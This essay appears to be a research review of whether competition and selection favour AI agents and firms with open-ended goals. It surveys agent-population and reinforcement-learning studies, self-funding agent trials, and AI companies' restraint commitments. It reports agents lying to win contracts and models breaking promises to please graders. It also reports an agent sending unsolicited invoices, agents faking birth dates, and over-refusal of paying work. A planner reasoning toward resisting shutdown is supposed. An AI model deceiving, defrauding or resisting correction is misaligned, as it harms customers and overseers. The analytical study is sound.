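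All the agents had the same open-ended instruction, to finish with as many units as possible. Over ten generations, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those running Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and those running GPT-4o became less trusting. The models are now old, and results varied between runs. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that there was no neutral condition, so the changes may have come partly from the way each model rewrites strategies rather than from selection.

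### Winning customers and contracts

Companies can also train a model directly on what customers choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

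The trained models won slightly more often. They won at most 57.5% of contests against the original model, where 50% would be a tie. Harmful content also became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

El and Zou report some large relative increases, but most of the underlying rates were low. In the worst case, the share of social media posts by Alibaba's Qwen model that contained false information rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. For Meta's Llama model, the share of sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, and the share of social media posts with false information fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

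Llama's gains also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Lies can explain little of this, because only 2.6% of pitches were misleading, and even if all of those had won, they would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to the win rate. Most of the improvement must have come from better writing or some other change. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though they hardly won more often, so some of the increase in dishonesty may be a side effect of training rather than the reason for success. A control group of models trained on randomly chosen messages would help to distinguish these two explanations.

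Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, found much more lying when agents bid for contracts. In 50 invented scenarios, two agents with private lists of their real abilities, costs and deadlines each tried to persuade a client, played by GPT-4o. Afterward, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. With no mention of deception in its instructions, GPT-5 went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

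Before revising their instructions, the six models each told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of their first bids. They rarely won at that stage, so their later success must have depended on how they lied or on something else they learned. Ying and colleagues also tried telling agents to favor honesty when they revised their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract and included falsehoods in only about 40% of its turns, but it made more false claims per session than before.

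This experiment tests learning more than selection, because each agent revised its instructions once and no agent was replaced by a copy of another. Lying was also unusually safe, because the client chose on the basis of promises and never found out whether the winner could keep them. Bidders would face different incentives if they had reputations to protect or if customers could sue. Another GPT-4o agent judged which claims were false, although Ying and colleagues report that it usually agreed with human judges.

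What competition favored in both experiments was persuasion, and sometimes weaker scruples, neither of which requires an open-ended goal.

### Selection during training

Most of the selection on today's models happens before release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which is called reward-seeking.

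A model can seek reward without cheating. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes a model that considers faking a test result, realizes that the grader would probably notice, and does the task properly. The model behaves as its developers intended, so training would not discourage its reward-seeking motive.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for the motive by changing what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise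 to a supervisor.

A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though not equally on every test.

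Højmark and colleagues expect more of this as companies expand reinforcement learning, because paying attention to the grader works in almost any task. But the effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such change.

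In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe mathematically why some traits become more common during training. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts. If they all involve the same kind of task, a habit that suits only that task can earn reward 1,000 times, just as a general strategy can. If the attempts are split equally among 100 kinds of task, the habit can earn reward only 10 times, while the general strategy can still earn it 1,000 times.

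*Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model with a similar result. In that model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

By the same reasoning, training could favor a habit of gathering resources if that habit helped with most tasks. This would be instrumental pressure within training. A typical coding exercise gives a model little opportunity to gather resources, because its budget is fixed and the exercise ends with a score. Months-long business simulations, in which early profits pay for later expansion, would give it much more practice at reinvesting.

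Reward-seeking need not be open-ended. A model that wants full marks on the current task has nothing more to gain once it gets them, and Redwood Research considers some form of reward-seeking the most notable candidate for an unintended motive that takes few resources to satisfy. But Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal, such as gaining influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted its descendants to keep spreading would always have more to gain.

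### The comparison nobody made

None of these experiments had agents with satiable goals compete for resources against agents with open-ended ones. The closest is Willis and colleagues' contest between selfish and collective instructions, but that is a different distinction. An agent that needs only 30 units has a satiable goal but still has a reason to keep its money until it has them, while an agent that wants everyone to become as rich as possible has an open-ended goal and a reason to contribute.

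The experiments also leave out reinvestment, the mechanism that is supposed to give expansionists their advantage. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, money protects an agent from bankruptcy but can't buy anything. An agent with 3,000 units answers one question per round, just like an agent with 300, and its average profit per round determines whether new agents copy it. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, scores reset to zero each generation. An agent that always wanted more couldn't use its gains to grow faster in either experiment.

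Even a better simulation would have to separate goals from behavior. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies Brennan and Lo's model of animals nesting in a valley or on a plateau to copies of an AI that must choose between two objectives. In both cases, the lineages that survive are those with a suitable mix of actions. Agents with very different goals could produce the same mix.

A direct test would let agents spend their earnings on more computing or more copies of themselves. Some agents would be told to earn a certain amount and stop, and others to earn as much as possible. A third group would have a limited goal far in the future, which would give them a reason to reinvest in the meantime. If this group grew as fast as the agents told to earn as much as possible, the advantage would come from reinvesting rather than from the open-ended goal. Repeating the test with owners who withdraw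 the profits would then show how much of any agent's growth depends on its owner.

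## Can AI agents support themselves without an owner?

In the experiments on populations of AI agents, people supplied the computers and paid the bills. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses which systems spread, requires agents that earn enough to cover their own running costs and pay for their own copies. Several groups tried to build such agents in 2026, but the agents have earned very little so far.

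### What a self-funding agent has to earn

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an analysis from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, set out what an AI system would need to keep itself running without people. First, it must break even:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent that only breaks even can survive, but to spread it must earn enough extra to pay for setting up a copy. Hosting companies will also shut some copies down, so the agents must start new copies faster than they lose old ones.

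These conditions fit into one formula. Let R be an agent's weekly revenue, C its weekly running costs (including failed attempts), K the cost of setting up a copy, and d the fraction of agents that stop running each week. An agent that spends its whole surplus on copying starts (R − C)/K copies a week, so the population's growth rate is (R − C)/K − d. It is positive only if:

R > C + d × K

Qu and colleagues cite a model whose developer puts its operating cost at about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. Suppose a copy costs $200 to set up and 10% of agents stop each week. For the population to grow, each agent must earn more than $188 a week. If each earns $228 and spends the surplus on new copies, the population grows by 20% a week. Eventually the copies would compete for the same customers, and growth would end when weekly revenue per agent fell to $188.

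An agent's developer may want a share of its earnings. Qu and colleagues describe copies that keep everything they earn, copies that share a wallet with the developer, and copies that pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect the last two arrangements to appear early because developers profit from them. Blind selection would favor the copies that keep everything. In the example, an agent that gives half its surplus to its developer grows by 5% a week instead of 20%. With that 15-point advantage, agents that pay nothing would grow from holding 1% of resources to holding half in about 31 weeks, unless developers spent their income on more copies.

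The agents in this analysis keep whatever goal their developer gave them, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. Survival is a satiable goal, but an agent that copies itself as insurance against shutdown could spread as fast as one that wants unlimited revenue, because the formula includes only the rate of copying. Qu and colleagues think the technical means for agents to copy themselves already exist, so money may limit copying more than technology does.

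### Agents that had to pay their way

Automaton, open-source software from a project called Conway Research, gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet and lets it rent servers and edit its own code. Its documentation defines an automaton partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of a February interview with its creator, thousands of automatons were already running. But Wen was buying their server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and Wen had maxed out several personal credit cards. Wen was vague about which strategies made money and expected most attempts to fail. Wen's money was therefore funding at least part of the population's growth. That growth also depended on people choosing to download the software, which is closer to domestication than to blind selection.

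In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each and let them try to survive on the open internet. None earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. One agent, Sami, writing as samiopenlife, conceded in *the paper got rejected here is what it cost*, "I do not pay for my own existence." On day 85, Sami sold a stranger a book of its essays for $5. This was the first outside income any of the agents had earned on its own, and it equaled eight hours of the allowance.

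Early in the experiment, the software woke the agent every five minutes, and waking up only to go back to sleep used most of its daily budget.

The agents' instructions may also have mattered. OpenLife runs on an agent platform whose standard prompt told agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. The researchers deleted that instruction and told the agents they were artificial life. Activity that the agents started on their own then rose steeply, but the extra activity didn't earn enough to cover its cost. The researchers made other changes around the same time and can't separate the effects.

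Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' difficulties to both the design of the internet and the agents' own limitations. Phone verification and CAPTCHA tests are designed for human users, so people had to open accounts for the agents. People also had to repair breakdowns. The agents were much worse at finding problems worth solving than at solving problems they were given.

Other agents begged for money. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Futurism journalist Tangermann (2026) describes more than a dozen emails sent over six weeks by agents on a platform called iLands. Many asked Futurism to pay them for articles. One agent, Yun, wrote that every action drained its budget and that its service had received no orders in 26 days. Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Tangermann points out that Futurism could get AI-written articles from ChatGPT for free. Yun was therefore also competing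 with free chatbots. Donations count as revenue too, so if agents earned more from begging than from work, blind selection would favor agents that were good at begging.

### Told to make as much money as possible

The OpenLife agents were trying to survive, whereas the agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) had an open-ended instruction: "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each of the seven agents ran a different leading model and had 72 hours, a computer, an email address, a way to take payments and a bank account with $300.

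The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. Nobody bought anything. The only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 from their accounts, and running the models cost about $2,800 more, for a total loss of nearly $3,200.

Two agents tried to get money by billing strangers. One, running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to audit people's code. When email providers blocked its advertising, it switched to sending invoices, because the payment company Stripe would deliver them. It sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who hadn't ordered anything. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. The other, running Grok 4.5, sent $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled all the invoices.

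Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of its time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping didn't save the agents their own money. Running the models cost more than the $2,100 that the seven agents started with, so Bottleneck Labs must have paid for it separately. An agent might reasonably wait for replies to its emails, but a business trying to make as much money as possible would have found other work to do during those 40 hours.

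The agents lacked the skill to find customers, and most also lacked the drive to keep looking. An open-ended instruction therefore doesn't reliably produce an agent that tries to expand. This matters for the selection argument because a developer who writes "as much as you can" in a prompt has not necessarily created a competitor that grows.

Such an agent can still do harm. The agents cost about $450 each on average, and the Qwen agent could have covered that if its targets had paid 4% of what it billed them. Fraud might let some agents support themselves before useful work does. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays better, even if its developer did not intend this.

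Three days is little time to start a business, but having an existing one didn't help in an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The agent took over a phone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to grow it as much as possible. It gained five users, brought in no new revenue and lost $447.

### Fifteen more businesses

Newer models did better in a test that ended in December 2026, though they still lost money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules, which banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. The losses below exclude the cost of running the models.

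| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra finished first because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Andon Labs said the model won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that the model based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

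If a market had copied the most profitable agents after those 77 hours, it would have copied the least active ones. When every available business loses money, an agent that keeps expanding loses it faster. Similarly, Kelly's gambler should bet nothing when he has no advantage over the odds. Blind selection would start to favor expansion only once the typical new business could cover its costs.

Claude Fable 5.2 may not be far from supporting itself. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 and took in $698. All its customers came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, so the businesses would almost have broken even before paying for computing and any cost of filling the extra orders.

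Scruples also affected how much the agents could do alone. GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a form. Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a birth date, and it completed tasks that the others passed to a person. If websites still require a human identity, blind selection will favor agents that are willing to fake one.

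Longer trials have lost money too. The newsletter *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* describes a software company run by eleven agents, with one human setting its direction. In 30 days it built seven products, but its computing cost 24 times what it earned. Its founders concluded that reaching customers was harder than making the products. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent running on Gemini managed a café in Stockholm with human staff, and in about a month spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was on setup, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, apparently because it forgot what it had already bought.

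Agents look more capable in simulations. GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine business with an average of $15,515, according to the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could reach about $63,000.

### Doing paid work and finding it

AI agents have improved much faster at work that somebody assigns them. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) puts the projects' combined value at more than $144,000, or about $600 each. The last column below shows what an agent would earn on average if clients paid $600 for each acceptable project and nothing for the rest.

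| Date | Best agent | Acceptable projects | Average earnings per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $248 |

In the July test, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. An agent that spent the full amount would need to succeed 25% of the time to break even. By this rough measure, the best agent lost $53 per attempt in July and gained $98 per attempt in November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The estimate assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.

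It also assumes that clients keep hiring an agent that fails them more than half the time, and that prices don't fall when thousands of agents offer the same service. Standards may be higher elsewhere. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

Most importantly, each agent in the index starts with a client, written instructions and the necessary files. A self-funding agent would have to find the client first, and Bottleneck Labs' agents and the eleven-agent company failed at this step. Agents might become good at selling as quickly as they became good at drawing and animation, and could then meet the budget condition within a few years or sooner. Until then, an agent has a large advantage if a person or firm finds its customers, opens its bank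 account and covers its losses in bad months. Such an agent can spread without covering its own costs, as long as its owner is willing to pay for more copies.

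## What if the open-ended goal belongs to the owner, not the AI?

The businesses that AI agents ran in 2026 depended on people or firms to fund them, so the owner's aims may matter more than the agent's. An owner who always wants more can keep expanding a business with agents that each finish a limited task and stop, because the owner can give them another task.

### A company whose agents all stop

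Suppose a company makes bicycles at a total cost of $400 each and sells them for $440. Three AI agents run it. Every quarter, a planner works out how many bicycles the company can afford to make, a purchasing agent buys the parts for that many, and a sales agent sells the finished bicycles, after which all three agents stop.

The company starts with $400,000, enough for 1,000 bicycles. It sells them for $440,000, which pays for 1,100 the next quarter. If the owner never withdraws any money and customers keep buying, the company makes about 9,850 bicycles a quarter after six years, even though none of the agents has the goal of making it grow.

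The open-ended goal here is the owner's, since the owner chose to put every dollar back into production and could have told the agents to stay at 2,000 bicycles. But suppose the owner gets tired of making these decisions and tells the planner to raise profit as much as it can. The planner now has an open-ended goal too, while the other two agents' goals remain bounded. Perhaps nobody has an open-ended goal. The owner might die and leave the shares to a trust whose rules require it to reinvest all profits. The heirs might be content with less, and the trustees might only be following the rules, but the company would still grow.

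One way to tell whether the open-ended goal belongs to the owner or the AI is to ask who would object if the company stopped at 5,000 bicycles. Competition between companies can't favor one case over the other, because the company grows at 10% a quarter in both.

Competition could still push owners to give the planner an open-ended goal. Suppose the owner asks for 10% growth a quarter, and the planner stops looking for plans once it finds one that achieves this. A rival's planner has no such target and finds a way to grow by 15% a quarter. By the odds formula, companies like the rival would go from 1% to 50% of resources in about 26 years. The owner could raise the target, but would first have to know that 15% was possible.

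### What changes for risk

If a regulator orders the bicycle company to close, the sales agent has some reason to finish the quarter's sales but no reason to keep running after that. It gains nothing by copying itself to another server or hiding its goal. This assumes its developers succeeded in giving it a bounded goal.

The owner has much more reason to fight the order, and the agents can help. The owner might ask one to write to 500 legislators by Friday, another to find a country with looser rules, and a third to store backup copies of the company's software there. These are all limited tasks, so agents that don't care about their own survival can still help a company survive. They might refuse to do anything illegal, as a human employee might, but the owner chooses which agents to use.

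A planner told to raise profit without limit is itself under instrumental pressure. Closing the company would end its profits, a more cautious planner would probably earn less, and a cap on production would rule out the planner's best plans, so it has a reason to oppose all three. It can also act through the bounded agents. If it tells the purchasing agent to rent spare servers in three countries, that agent may see only an ordinary order. An owner can weaken this pressure by telling the planner to care only about the current quarter, but the planner would still have a reason to avoid interruptions until the quarter ends.

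Keeping the open-ended goal out of the AI makes the world safer if human owners are easier to restrain than AI systems. People disagree about whether owners will be.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if every AI system follows its instructions. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI can do the same work, these institutions will no longer need people, and people will have less power to steer them.

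Suppose the bicycle company used to have 100 employees. They could strike, or refuse to dump paint in the river, and they spent their wages on things that people want. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Once agents replace the employees, the government collects less tax from wages and more from the company's profits, so it has more reason to please the company. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens. A government with automated police would also no longer have to worry about officers refusing its orders.

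They expect competition to drive the change, because companies that insist on close human supervision will lose to those that don't. Remedies can also create new problems. For example, taxing AI profits and giving the money to citizens makes them depend even more on the government, while it depends even less on them. People might at first grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, like the bounded firms that lose share without losing wealth. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, until some people couldn't afford necessities.

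This argument requires fewer expansionists than the selection argument, because a manager who only wants to keep a company alive will also replace workers if rivals are doing so. But it requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and stop it. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, but still believe people can intervene in time.

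### Why human owners may be easier to restrain

Courts can find a human owner and seize their property. Governments can tax owners, and voters can elect politicians who will. Owners can also be satisfied with what they have, and in Hurst and Pugsley's survey most new founders didn't want their business to be as large as possible. Unlike Carlsmith's power maximizers, which care only about growth, even an owner who always wants more money usually cares about other things, such as family and reputation, which gives others something to bargain with.

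Owners also die. Suppose an expansionist's fortune is passed on every 30 years on average, and half of it goes to people with bounded goals. This moves about 2.3% of expansionists' resources to bounded owners each year. If expansionists had a growth advantage of 5% a year, they would level off at about 54% of all resources. With an advantage of 2%, they would lose share.

But a company doesn't have to shrink when its owner dies. The shares pass to someone else, and the company can keep reinvesting. Ownership also doesn't guarantee lasting control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

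Lawsuits, taxes and elections also work only if governments are willing to act against rich companies. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will become less willing as they come to depend on those companies. Human ownership is therefore most reassuring while governments still need their citizens' work and taxes.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

Two AI companies have tried to limit their own aims while competing with others that didn't. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion, so it created a company that could take investment but capped what investors could earn. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first group of investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021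 that these were in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

The cap limited investors' returns, not OpenAI's growth. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose mission, to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, has no obvious end point. So the company could have investors who would be satisfied with a finite return and still have a reason to expand without limit.

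A low cap can make a risky company impossible to fund. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that their money will grow 50-fold and a 90% chance that they will lose it all. Without a cap, $1 billion has an expected return of $5 billion. With a cap of eight times the investment, the expected return is $800 million, less than they put in. They would do better to invest in a rival with the same prospects and no cap.

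OpenAI (2024) gave a similar reason for wanting to change its structure. Big companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, OpenAI needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure* cites a Reuters report that the company had promised investors it would remove its profit cap within two years. In May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025).

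OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that every shareholder now owns ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Investors may have wanted more than they got from OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI had planned to give the company control of its operations, but it kept the nonprofit in charge after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, says the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. The campaign had earlier warned that the new company's directors would no longer have a duty to put the mission ahead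 of investors.

Competition for capital therefore led OpenAI to remove the cap on returns, while the law helped preserve the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the company would have failed with the cap. Investors and employees also stood to gain from removing it.

The Foundation may also mostly let its wealth grow. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or one four-thousandth of what it held at the end of the year. By then it had owned its new stake for only two months, so later years will be more informative.

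### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped this promise on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism).

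The original promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that an escape clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without similar ones. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the promise makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

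Anthropic's policy still commits it to delaying highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. The commitment is weaker in a close race with a careless rival, when Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing.

Both companies changed their own rules before a rival could drive them out of business. In the selection argument, this is a failure of heredity, because a bounded aim didn't last even within the company that adopted it. The firm that rewrites its stocking agent's prompt because it is losing customers is a similar case.

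Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the company's filing to mean that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. ABC News expected pressure for profits to test Anthropic's commitment to its mission (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

Less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster, but one morning's trading can't show why they bought, especially since rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

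*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How far a company falls behind depends on how often it pauses. If a company that doubles in size every year loses six weeks once, it ends up about 8% smaller than it would have been, and can then grow as fast as its rivals. If it loses six weeks before every new model, and each model otherwise takes six months, it grows by only about 76% a year. Rivals that never paused could then go from 1% of resources to half in about 35 years.

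Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also favor restraint. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though he wants laws that would slow all the leading companies together.

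OpenAI has also delayed its stock market listing, which would have brought in money. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reports that Altman put it on hold because of concerns about safety and alignment.

### Firms that have kept limited aims

Outside AI, some firms have kept unusual aims for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation, set up by the brewer J. C. Jacobsen in 1876, supports scientific research and still controls the Carlsberg brewing company. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less and survived longer than others. This fits Dutta and Radner's result that a firm lasts longer if it keeps a large reserve instead of paying out its profits.

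Companies owned by foundations can still grow very large. A foundation also controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, which was for a time the most valuable company in Europe. A foundation can pursue growth especially patiently, since it doesn't die and outsiders can't buy it.

These firms could also pay for much of their growth out of profits, so they didn't have to satisfy new investors. Leading AI companies need far more capital. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. A small bookkeeping service that rents a model needs almost no capital by comparison, and its owner can more easily decide that it is large enough.

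Benefit corporations, which must consider a public purpose as well as their shareholders' interests, offer weaker evidence. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and the clothing company Patagonia. The first US state law creating them dates from 2010, so nobody knows how they fare over several generations. The legal form also doesn't limit growth, and in Delaware shareholders can vote to abandon it.

Cooperatives have a longer record. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (2014), Burdín found that worker-run firms in Uruguay were roughly 30% less likely to close in a given period than comparable conventional firms. Some large cooperatives do fail. Fagor, the appliance maker in Spain's Mondragon group of cooperatives, went bankrupt in 2013.

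A cooperative may survive well and still stay small, because each new member shares in the income. Suppose 100 workers bring in $10 million a year after all costs except their pay, and 50 more would add $4 million. A conventional owner who pays each worker $60,000 would hire them, since their wages would total $3 million. In a cooperative that divides its income equally, hiring them would reduce each member's income from $100,000 to about $93,000, so the members have a reason to stop at 100.

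AI agents could remove this limit. If they brought in the same $4 million at a cost of $1 million and took no share of the income, each of the 100 members would receive $130,000. The cooperative would then have the same reason to expand as a conventional firm.

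## Do other agents, firms and states hold back conspicuous expansionists?

An expansionist may meet resistance from outside even if its owners never restrain it. Rivals can form alliances against it, customers can leave, and neighbors can refuse to trade. If this resistance grows with the expansionist's size, it can cancel the growth advantage even where no law sets a limit.

Suppose an agent earns $100,000 a year on every $1 million it controls. Suppose also that opposition costs it $500 a year times the square of its holdings in millions of dollars, because a larger agent alarms more people and alarms each of them more.

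| Size | Earnings per year | Cost of opposition | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $150 million | $15 million | $11.25 million | $3.75 million |
| $200 million | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |

Growth increases profit until an agent reaches $100 million. At that size, another $1 million brings in $100,000 and provokes opposition that costs about $100,000 more. A profit maximizer stops there, and from outside it looks like a bounded agent. An agent that values size itself, like Carlsmith's power maximizers, would keep growing to $200 million, where opposition costs as much as it earns.

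This penalty limits the size of each expansionist but not their combined share. If new expansionists keep appearing, they can still gain share together even if each stops at $100 million. Their combined share levels off only if opposition increases with it. For example, if expansionists have a growth advantage of 20% a year when rare, and lose one percentage point of it for every two points of share they gain, they level off at 40% of all resources.

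### Alliances against the strongest state

According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate a system of many states, the others stop it by arming themselves or joining forces. The usual example is Europe between 1495 and 1815, where every bid for domination failed, including Napoleon's.

Elsewhere the record of balancing is much worse. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of premodern and non-European systems, including Assyria, Rome, and ancient India and China. One state repeatedly ended up controlling the others. Distant states left resistance to the expansionist's neighbors, weak states joined the strongest one, and governments often couldn't tell which rival was the greatest threat. These cases show that balancing isn't a universal law, but not how often it fails in general, because they include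 some of history's most successful empires. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarizes a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the strong versions of the theory don't fit the evidence, though a weak version might.

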